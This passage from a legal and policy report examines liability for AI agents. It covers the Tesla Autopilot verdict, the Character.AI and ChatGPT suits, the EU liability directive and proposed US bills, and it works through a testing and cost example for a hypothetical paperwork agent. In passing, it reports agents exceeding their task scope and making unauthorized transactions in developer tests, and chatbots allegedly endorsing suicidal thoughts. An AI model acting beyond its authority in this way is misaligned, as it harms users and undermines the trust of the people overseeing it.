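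The advertising was still relevant to the other claims. Whether a danger is obvious depends on what a reasonable person would think, so it didn't matter whether McGee had seen a particular statement. Cummings also used the company's public statements to support her opinion that a reasonable consumer would have expected the car to avoid the collision.

The distinction matters for agents because they can harm people who never bought them. Suppose the paperwork agent reorders the wrong medicine for a customer's elderly father, and the medicine makes him ill. He couldn't bring this kind of claim over a slogan he never saw. But if a court treated the agent as a product, he could use the slogan as evidence of how safe ordinary customers expected the agent to be.

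### The verdict

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. McGee was not a defendant at the trial because he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. Insurance Journal reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Dividing Tesla's share by 0.33 gives total compensation of about $129 million.

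| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation before the split | About $129 million |
| McGee's 67%, which Tesla does not owe | About $86 million |
| Tesla's 33% | About $43 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Total that Tesla owes | About $243 million |

Before the trial the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, and Tesla refused, Fortune (2025) reports.

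Most of the damages are punitive, meant to punish the defendant and discourage others. Florida allows punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For carmakers, the standard is a "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". In February 2025, a Florida appeals court had ruled in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, that the plaintiff could not seek punitive damages because Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards.

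Bloom let the jury consider them anyway. She noted that the *Banner* court had ruled at an earlier stage, with less evidence. The Benavides plaintiffs had evidence that the NTSB had warned Tesla, that other manufacturers had avoided the danger and that Tesla could have done the same. A jury could conclude that the company had put product development and profit ahead of people's lives. According to Marquette Law School, there were also suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash.

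The same kind of evidence would hurt an AI developer. A company that never learned of a danger may have been careless, but it faces much less risk of punishment than one that received a specific warning, had a remedy available and kept advertising as before.

### Why an injured driver might have recovered nothing

If McGee had been the one hurt, the same jury findings could have left him with no compensation. Under pure comparative fault, an injured person's share of the blame reduces their damages but never eliminates them. Most states use a modified version, in which the person gets nothing once their share reaches about half.

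If McGee had suffered $10 million of harm and sued Tesla, he would have received $3.3 million in a state with the pure rule and nothing in a state with the modified rule, because he bore 67% of the blame. Florida switched to the modified rule in 2023, after this lawsuit had begun. Benavides Leon and Angulo bore none of the blame, so the modified rule would not have stopped them from recovering Tesla's 33%.

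Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette Law School, so the large verdict in *Benavides* is a poor guide to what a typical victim could expect. The rule also weakens a company's incentive to protect careless users, since the company may owe nothing if a jury blames the user for most of an accident.

Tesla has done better in other cases. It won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. It settled a case over the death of another driver, named Huang, just before trial. Huang had been playing a game on his phone.

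### The appeal

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that the 2019 Model S was not defective, that McGee alone caused the injuries and that Tesla had provided extensive warnings. It also said the jury should not have heard Musk's statements or evidence about dissimilar accidents. Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Electrek reports that Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

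Business groups supported Tesla in July. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding several more. The Chamber says that companies will leave out new safety features if that is the law, and that some of the features missing from Tesla's car would have created their own dangers. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake when nothing is there and cause a crash behind it.

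The concern about braking is reasonable, but it applies much less to geofencing, which would have disabled a feature on roads where Tesla had already told drivers, in the manual, not to use it. The Chamber also says that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. That may be true of emergency braking, but it doesn't answer the argument that McGee would have watched the road if he had been steering the car himself.

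Tesla's best argument against that theory is about causation. Moore accepted that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Cummings admitted that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. Still, a driver who has to steer at 62 miles an hour on a dark road can't look at the floor for long without leaving his lane, so it was reasonable to let a jury decide. The plaintiffs told Bloom that they weren't demanding a perfect car, but that Tesla "easily could have made a far less deadly one".

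The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability, partly because of *Banner*. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis, since the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That argument is weak because a company can be responsible for a third of an accident and still have behaved recklessly.

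The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia make a narrower argument. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report on their brief, they want the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is three times the compensation. The cap would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, but far more than the jury awarded if it counts the full $129 million. Tesla argues that only its own share counts, and that the Constitution limits the punitive damages to no more than that share.

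| If the appeals court upholds liability and | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the award alone | $200 million | $243 million |
| allows three times Tesla's share | $128 million | $170 million |
| allows an amount equal to Tesla's share | $43 million | $85 million |
| allows no punitive damages | None | $43 million |

The court could also order a new trial. Tesla argues that it is entitled to one if even one of the theories on which Bloom instructed the jury lacks support in the evidence, so a mistake about the warnings might undo the verdict even if the jury based it mainly on the design.

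The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. Florida's legislature may also change the law for later cases. A state senate bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

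## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

The jury in *Benavides* had to divide the blame between a carmaker and a driver. An agent often involves a third party, the deployer, which has built the developer's model into its own app. A car is plainly a product, but American courts disagree about whether software is one, which matters because strict liability covers only products. If an agent is a service, an injured person generally has to prove that somebody was negligent.

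### *Garcia* and the meaning of "product"

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so she decided only whether the law allowed the claims.

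Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. Florida follows section 402A of the 1965 Restatement, which gives examples of products, such as a car and a chair, but doesn't define the term. Courts generally refuse to treat words, ideas and images as products. But in 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit. The plaintiff blamed the app for distracting the driver, so the claim was about the app's design, not any idea it expressed.

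Conway made the same distinction. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia alleged that the app was defectively designed because it didn't check ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. She also complained about the characters' remarks about suicide, which were content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

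Sayidali's *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* illustrates the distinction between a product and its content with a book of sonnets, where the physical book is a product but the poems are not. The comparison fits a language model badly because a developer trains the system that composes the words, whereas a printer has no influence over the poems. A character's human mannerisms are a design choice, but they consist largely of what the character says.

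Agents may be easier to classify because they act. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which pilots use much like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be a product, as the charts are. An agent that submits the wrong form resembles a faulty chart, while one that tells a patient which medicines to stop is closer to the mushroom book.

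The company also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. Conway let it rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. This left the question open, so another developer could raise the argument again with evidence about the choices its staff make when they train a model. Commentators have made her decision sound more final than it was. scenarica's *The Warning Label* says she reasoned that the output lacked the human intent the First Amendment requires, and Futurism's *Bells Tolling* says she swatted the argument down.

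The decision doesn't bind other judges, and no appeals court has reviewed it. Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties agreed to settle the following January.

### Later American cases

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Coordination only puts similar cases before one judge, so the proceeding's title, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product. Bernard and Hendrix report that the lawyers behind four more suits, filed in October, expect them to join. One of these suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On 1 December,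 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

A federal judge may have to answer the product question too. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and plaintiffs in two suits, one in state court and one in federal court, blame ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the federal judge refused OpenAI's request to make the federal suit wait for the state one. Both suits include strict liability claims, so the courts could disagree.

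Google has challenged the distinction that Conway drew. In May it asked a judge to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a man who used its Gemini chatbot, arguing that the complaint mentions design but is really about the chatbot's output, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026).

The closest decision against product status is *K.G.M.*, a California case against Meta and YouTube. The court decided that social media platforms are not products, so the product liability claims never reached the jury, but the plaintiffs won on negligence. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that other California courts have ruled differently on product status. The *K.G.M.* court also separated design from content when it considered the First Amendment, as Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*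 explains.

*K.G.M.* suggests that a plaintiff can win even if the court doesn't treat what harmed her as a product, though she loses some advantages, such as California's rule that a product's maker may have to justify its design.

Some claims, such as defamation, don't depend on whether an AI system is a product. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false accusations by its Bard chatbot.

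### When the supplier of a model is liable

*Garcia* also raised the question of whether a company can be liable for its technology in someone else's app. Under the 1998 Restatement, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective and causes harm. The maker can also be liable for a sound component if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and the combination is defective.

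Conway let Garcia's claim against Google as a supplier continue because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied computing services tailored to Character Technologies' needs. Conway said that Google would not count as a supplier merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to a model Google had described publicly. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product, because Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had reported the dangers of the underlying model.

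A developer that sells access to its model on standard terms participates much less in each deployer's app than Google allegedly did in Character.AI. It could still be liable for a defect in the model itself. Sayidali suggests that suppliers require safety tests or content filters before a customer builds their model into a consumer product. That advice carries some risk because a developer that supervises the work also participates in it. But a developer that stays out loses the chance to prevent harm and could still be liable for a defective model.

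### The EU's liability directive

The EU has settled by legislation whether software counts as a product for liability purposes, which American courts are still debating. Its new liability directive, 2024/2853, covers software whether customers install it on a device or use it through the cloud, so a developer can't avoid the directive by calling its agent a service. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

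It is unclear whether the directive covers a chatbot's bad advice, because its preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the reader could argue that the software had malfunctioned, and the developer would cite *Krone*. The reader's argument seems better, because producing the advice is what the software does, but the court has yet to decide such a case.

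Courts must consider a product's presentation, its foreseeable use, its ability to learn after release, and the foreseeable effects of other products that customers use with it. An agent that works well alone could therefore be defective if it predictably goes wrong when it interacts with another company's agent.

If a defective model makes a deployer's app defective, the developer and the deployer are both liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the app's design or from the deployer's instructions.

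The maker of a physical product can often defend itself by showing that the fault probably arose after the sale. The directive removes that defence if the fault lies in software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. This will affect agents more than most products, because developers usually host and update their agents.

Another defence protects a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. A developer that hosts an agent keeps control for as long as customers use the agent, so it can't rely on what scientists knew at launch. Member states may also refuse this defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old rules, and the directive lets such exceptions continue.

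An injured person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply, if the maker broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The maker can rebut the presumption in each case. In countries where claimants could rarely obtain a company's internal test results, the disclosure rule may matter as much as the definition of a product.

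Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't by themselves trigger liability under the directive. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. A European customer with the invented $9,000 hospital bill would have to rely on national contract, consumer or negligence law, which varies between countries.

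The liability directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person can't enforce the directive directly against a company. Judges there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

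The directive sets out who pays for an injury, while the AI Act sets out who must test and document a high-risk system. Article 25 of the Act moves those duties from the developer to another business if that business puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The employer that screens CVs with a general-purpose assistant could take on a provider's duties in the third way.

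The developer then stops being the provider of that system. It normally has to help the new provider with information and technical access, but it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a usage policy therefore has a direct legal effect.

The sentence may not help a developer whose promotional video shows the agent ranking job applicants. The employer would then arguably have used the system as intended, and the developer would have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

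Article 25 will have little practical effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models already apply and usually stay with the model's developer. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a business that retrains such a model takes on those duties only if it uses more than about a third of the original training's computing power, and few deployers will use nearly that much.

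Under the liability directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. But a change that the maker authorised counts as within its control, so a developer that sells a tool for customising its model can't easily avoid responsibility for what customers do with that tool.

### Can a contract move a duty to an injured person?

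Developers also allocate responsibility by contract. For example, a usage policy may forbid medical uses, and an indemnity clause may require the deployer to repay the developer if an injured person sues. These terms bind the companies that sign them, but they generally can't take away the rights of somebody who never agreed to them.

In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), the California Supreme Court considered whether a carmaker and a dealer could limit their responsibility for a defective car. Chester Vandermark lost control of a six-week-old Ford and hit a light post, injuring himself and his sister. He blamed the brakes. Ford said that it had left the final inspection to the dealer, and the dealer said that its sales contract, which the sister had not signed, limited its liability. The court held that Ford remained responsible for the finished car however it divided up the work, and that the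 dealer was strictly liable whatever its contract said.

By analogy, a developer could pay a deployer to test its agent but would still be liable if the agent was defective. An indemnity would only determine which company finally paid. It can improve safety if it puts the cost on the company that can prevent the harm, but it reduces safety if a large developer imposes it on a small deployer that can't inspect the model.

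Deployers can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, either. A German appeals court has held a medical practice liable for misrepresentations by the chatbot on its website, rejecting the defence that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the decision is consistent with a Canadian one from 2024, in which Air Canada had to compensate a passenger because its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Both cases concerned what businesses told their customers, so they don't show how a court would divide the cost between a deployer and its developer.

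Terms of service can affect a user's claim more than a third party's. According to scenarica, when Winters sued OpenAI, the company replied that it warns users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance. Such a term may serve as a warning, and a jury may assign more of the blame to a user who ignored it, but it does not affect the claim of someone who never used ChatGPT.

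Users also have obligations to the businesses their agents deal with. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an automated program can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed its actions. If an agent orders the wrong wheelchair, the user may have to pay the shop and then try to recover the money from the developer.

### Proposals to change who is liable

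Proposals differ on whether to widen or narrow developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from advanced AI, published Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems. California's AB 316 is already law and applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm.

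| | AI LEAD Act | Model bill | AB 316 | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A deployer can be liable if it intentionally misuses or substantially modifies a system | Courts consider whether the developer planned for foreseeable misuse and built safeguards against it | A defendant can't blame the AI's autonomy but can argue that the harm was unforeseeable or someone else's fault | The professional remains responsible for using the system carefully |
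| Warnings | The developer is liable for inadequate ones | They must enable distributors, deployers and users to avoid the harm | No rule | The developer must disclose known limitations to qualify for protection |
| Claims | The developer is liable for breaking an express warranty | No new rule; existing fraud and warranty law still applies | No rule | No protection for fraud |
| Contracts | Restricts terms that limit the developer's liability | Voids indemnities in the developer's favour and waivers by users | No rule | No rule |

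The model bill goes furthest because it would treat an AI model's harmful outputs as part of the product, whether or not anyone foresaw them. This would remove the distinction Conway drew in *Garcia*. But a state can't legislate away a First Amendment defence, so developers would probably make the same argument under the Constitution.

Some of the bill's provisions address problems that existing law handles badly. A court could find a model defective despite its approval button if nobody could realistically use the button under working conditions. This would be a serious question for many agents, since users of Claude Code approve more than nine in ten permission prompts. The bill would also require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case, so developers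 would gain less by not looking for problems.

By contrast, the model bill contains nothing specific about advertising. Even so, courts would still apply the state's existing tests for defects, and would consider a developer's advertising under the consumer expectations test. The bill would not help the knee customer, whose loss was purely financial.

Supporters of developer liability argue that only developers know how they designed and tested their models, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to businesses that can't run such tests themselves. This argument is persuasive for defects in the model but less so for how an app uses it, because the deployer chooses the setting and often knows its customers better than the developer does.

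Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* predicts that if developers face broad liability for advice that later leads to harm, some of the information users find most useful will be what they withhold first. Medical answers are an obvious example. This is a serious objection to holding a developer strictly liable for every answer its chatbot gives. It hardly applies to an agent that submits a form without showing it to the user, because adding a check would not deprive anyone of information.

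The RISE Act would protect developers who publish how their model works and where it fails. Its reasoning resembles the learned intermediary rule, and it makes the most sense where a professional actually reviews each result. The protection would not cover an agent that consumers use directly.

Other measures would limit what states can do. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override some of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Supporters of a single national rule say AI companies can't comply with fifty different sets of requirements. That complaint is reasonable for conflicting technical rules but weaker for liability, since carmakers already sell the same models in states with different product liability laws. If Congress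 overrode state liability law without creating a federal claim, some injured people would have nobody to sue.

### A wrong medicine and three responsible parties

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds the hypothetical paperwork agent into its app, and a woman uses the app to reorder medicine for her elderly father. The agent confuses two drugs with similar names, she approves the order without reading it, and he spends a month in hospital. His losses come to $1 million.

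The developer's usage policy forbade customers to let the agent choose medicines, and its contract requires the pharmacy to reimburse the developer for any damages the developer has to pay. But the developer's engineers knew that the model confused drug names. The pharmacy had switched off a check that compares each order with the doctor's prescription, because the check slowed customers down.

In this example, an American court treats the agent as a product, and a jury finds the pharmacy 50% responsible, the developer 30% and the daughter 20%. The pharmacy has since gone bankrupt and has only $100,000 of insurance, and the daughter has no savings.

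| Rule | Father receives | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| The father can collect the whole amount from any of them | $1 million | $900,000 |

States differ on which rule applies. Florida has largely adopted the first rule, while California often lets an injured person recover all financial losses, such as medical bills, from any one defendant. The indemnity does not change either row, because the bankrupt pharmacy cannot repay the developer. If the pharmacy were solvent, the clause would require it to repay the developer's $300,000, but would not change what the father received.

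Under the EU directive, the father could claim full compensation from the developer if a defect in the model had made the app defective. The developer would argue that the real defect was the pharmacy's decision to switch off the check. That is a fair criticism of the pharmacy's design, but it doesn't excuse a model that confuses drug names. The daughter's carelessness would not reduce her father's compensation, because he was the one injured. If she had taken the medicine herself, a court could reduce her compensation or refuse it.

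Read literally, the model bill would let the father collect the whole $1 million from the daughter and leave her to pursue the developer for its share. The bill defines a deployer as any person who uses a frontier model, even for private purposes, and makes deployers whose conduct helped cause the harm jointly liable with the developer. The AI Act avoids this problem by excluding personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer, and a state that adopted the model bill could do the same.

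## A worked example: the duties applied to one agent

Suppose the developer of the paperwork agent wants to advertise it as handling "all your paperwork, start to finish". Before running the advertisement, a careful developer would test the slogan, decide which precautions are worth taking, and keep a written record of both. The agent and its figures are invented, but the slogan is similar to ones real developers have used.

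### What real developers promise and disclose

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) advertised "handling complex tasks from start to finish". Its *Introducing dots* went further, describing the company's newer agents as "built to handle everything". People use such agents for paperwork. One reporter's dot helped fill out a document for an insurance broker by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reports that Google said testers had used auto browse, its agent for Chrome, for "filling out tedious online forms".

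The companies' help pages are more cautious. In *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google calls the feature experimental and tells users they are "responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including unexpected purchases. OpenAI warns that the safeguards in ChatGPT agent "don't eliminate all risks". Anthropic says of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, that "consequential decisions remain with the user". Anthropic's wording is the most useful because it divides the work between the agent and the user. But a customer may not recognise which decisions are consequential. For example, she may think choosing a procedure code is clerical work and learn that it matters only when the insurer refuses to pay.

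In *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google also advises users not to schedule tasks they find sensitive, because they may be unable to stop the agent's mistakes while offline. That advice is sensible for a general assistant, but the paperwork developer couldn't copy it. Most paperwork is sensitive, so the developer would be telling customers to avoid the agent's main job.

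The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model behind dots, also reports OpenAI's safety tests of these agents. In one test, the task's scope or the agent's permissions changed partway through, and the agent responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases. For another set of tests, OpenAI picked cases likely to go wrong and warned that the rates were "not necessarily representative of production". Because these tests measure whether an agent stays within its authority, a customer who wants to know how often it gets an insurance form right needs a different test.

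### Turning the slogan into testable statements

| Words in the slogan | What a customer may understand | Statement the developer can test |
|---|---|---|
| "All" | Any form she is likely to receive | The agent completes every common kind of paperwork, with a separate result for each kind |
| "Your paperwork" | Her own letters, bad scans and missing dates | The agent works from documents like those that customers really have |
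| "Start to finish" | She can hand the job over and do nothing more | The agent finds the documents, fills in the form and submits it on time, without help |

The developer's staff put together 300 test tasks. They count a task as a success only if the agent gets every answer right, submits the form on time and needs no help. The agent succeeds in 270. This measure is much stricter than the one in the earlier examples, the rate of wrong procedure codes (0.5%), because a mistake at any stage counts as a failure.

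No test of this size could support a claim of "all". If one task in 1,000 is a pension transfer, a random sample of 300 tasks has a 74% chance of containing none.

### Which advertisement the results support

The agent's success rate in the test is 270/300, or 90%. A different 300 tasks would probably give a slightly different figure, so the developer also needs a range. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, is

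(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.9), *n* is the number of tasks (300), and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. The result is roughly 86% to 93%.

A customer probably cares less about one task than about a year of them. If she gives the agent 20 tasks, and each independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that nothing goes wrong is

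0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or 12%. On average, two of her 20 tasks will go wrong. At the ends of the range, the chance of an error-free year is about 5% or 23%.

| Result | Wording it supports | Wording it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| 270 successes in 300 test tasks | "In our test, the agent completed 270 of 300 jobs without help" | "Completes all your paperwork" |
| A range of 86% to 93% | "About nine in ten of the jobs we tested" | "More than nine in ten" |
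| A 12% chance of 20 tasks without an error | "Expect to correct about two jobs in every 20" | "Start to finish" |

To give the customer a 90% chance of an error-free year, the agent would have to succeed on 99.5% of its tasks. Completing about 600 test tasks without failure would be reasonable evidence of that, since a less reliable agent would have less than a 5% chance of doing the same.

Comparative claims need different evidence. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "the world's best computer use model" and reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores support a claim that the model is better than its predecessor, but a claim that it is the world's best also needs rivals' scores. Even the best model may leave too many tasks unfinished to be advertised as working from start to finish.

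The 12% figure depends on errors being independent, but they may fall mostly on the same people. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds for nine customers out of ten and always fails for the tenth, perhaps because her documents are handwritten. The success rate is still 90%, but now 90% of customers have an error-free year.

Errors may also build up over a long series of tasks. OpenAI gave dots several related tasks in one continuing environment. The agents exceeded the scope of a task, without severe consequences, in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with twelve. If each task had carried the same independent risk, the rate for twelve tasks would have been about 14%. The difference may be chance, but customers will give the agent long series of tasks, so the paperwork developer should test those as well as single tasks.

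### If the test tasks differ from real ones

Suppose staff chose test tasks that were easy to collect, and the developer's logs then show that customers have a different mix.

| Kind of task | Test tasks | Successes | Share of customers' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine forms, such as a change of address | 180 | 174 (97%) | 40% |
| Claims and applications | 90 | 78 (87%) | 40% |
| Appeals and disputes | 30 | 18 (60%) | 20% |

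Weighting each success rate by customers' real use gives

0.4 × 0.967 + 0.4 × 0.867 + 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.85

The expected success rate falls to 85%, below the range of 86% to 93%. The range was calculated correctly, but it allows only for chance in drawing the sample, not for staff having drawn from the wrong tasks. Testing another 3,000 tasks in the same proportions would only narrow the range around the wrong number.

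Reweighting takes little work, but it can't make up for a small sample. With only 30 appeals in the test, the true success rate for appeals could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, so the developer should test more of them before publishing a figure. In the meantime, it could advertise: "Fills in your routine forms. Drafts your claims and appeals for you to check." Even routine forms go wrong about once in 30 tasks, so the agent should still show customers each form before sending it.

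### Is a confirmation screen worth its cost?

Customers give the agent a million tasks a month. About 2% are of a kind that the developer has never validated, such as choosing between pension options. Suppose 10% of these fail, at an average cost to the customer of $400. The expected loss each month is

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × $400 = $800,000

The developer could add a screen prompting the customer to check these tasks before the agent acts. The screen would cost $50,000 a month, including the value of customers' time. Under the Hand formula, which compares a precaution's cost with the loss it prevents, the screen is worthwhile if it prevents more than 6.25% of the loss.

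The developer could also block the tasks altogether. Customers would then lose the 18,000 that go well each month. If each is worth $25 to them, blocking would cost them $450,000 a month.

| Option | Remaining loss | Cost of the precaution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $800,000 | None | $800,000 |
| Add a screen that prevents 60% of the loss | $320,000 | $50,000 | $370,000 |
| Add a screen that customers click through, preventing 5% | $760,000 | $50,000 | $810,000 |
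| Block the tasks | None | $450,000 | $450,000 |

Whether the screen is the best or the worst option depends on whether customers read it. It beats blocking only if it prevents more than half of the loss. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, though customers may take more care over their own pensions. A screen that prevented 13.6% of the loss would pass the Hand test when compared with doing nothing, but it would be far worse than blocking.

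The 10% failure rate is the least certain number in the calculation because nobody has tested the agent on these tasks. If the true rate is 2%, the expected loss is only $160,000. A screen that works would still be worthwhile, but blocking would cost customers about three times as much as it saved. Testing the agent on a few hundred tasks would probably show which rate is closer to the truth, and would cost far less than a month of the wrong choice.

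The value of a successful task matters too. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* (2026), one woman says she got $250 back by having an agent handle returns of online purchases. If the average success were worth more than about $44, blocking would cost more than doing nothing, even with a 10% failure rate.

The developer also has to repeat the calculation when it changes the model. In deliberately difficult workplace tests by OpenAI, instructions on when to stop and ask for approval cut the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The tests did not measure how carefully a tired customer would read an approval request.

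Customers bear all of the $800,000, and negligence law rarely lets them recover purely financial losses. But the FTC's unfairness test also covers financial injury, so the same figures could matter in a case against the developer. A developer that counted only the damages it might have to pay could miss this legal risk and wrongly conclude that no precaution was worth $50,000.

### The record, duty by duty

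| Duty | Equivalent for the agent | Proof to keep | Sign of failure | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the intended use | A list of the tasks that the developer sells the agent for | Dated advertisements, sample prompts and videos, checked against the list | A video shows a task that isn't on the list | Analogy from device law. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Foresee misuse | A table of likely mistakes, shortcuts and attacks | The source and date of each estimate | Support staff keep hearing about a use that the table omits | Existing negligence law for physical injuries. ISO 14971 is an analogy |
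| Change the design | Blocked tasks, narrow permissions and checks before submission | The comparison of costs, and tests of the checks on customers | Customers approve forms within two seconds | Existing negligence law for physical injuries. EU liability directive for products released after 8 December 2026. US strict liability is unsettled |
| Warn | A message about the particular form before the agent submits it | Results from representative users | Many of them miss a wrong code | As for design. Device usability testing is an analogy |
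| Prove claims | A test for each statement in the slogan | Tasks, scoring rules, model version and results, all dated before the advertisement | The test tasks were easier than customers' own | Existing law on deceptive advertising |
| Choose a name | A name that doesn't lead people to stop checking | Answers from people who saw only the name | They would hand over pension choices unchecked | Existing law on deceptive advertising. Vehicle naming laws are an analogy |
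| Watch use after release | Monthly samples, and repeat tests after updates | Counts, thresholds and the action taken | Refusals rise while the advertisement keeps running | Existing law for continuing claims. Device incident reporting is an analogy |
| Preserve the record | Six years of tests, logs and incident reports | A searchable archive | Nobody can find the test behind a claim | Proposal, in the Future of Life Institute's model bill |

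If the developer can't finish the record before launch, it has a legal reason to start with its claims about the agent and the agent's name, because the duties covering them apply from the first advertisement, even if nobody is hurt. For safety, it should start with whichever untested task could do the most damage, and it can block the agent from doing that task while it works on the rest.

### A version sold only to businesses

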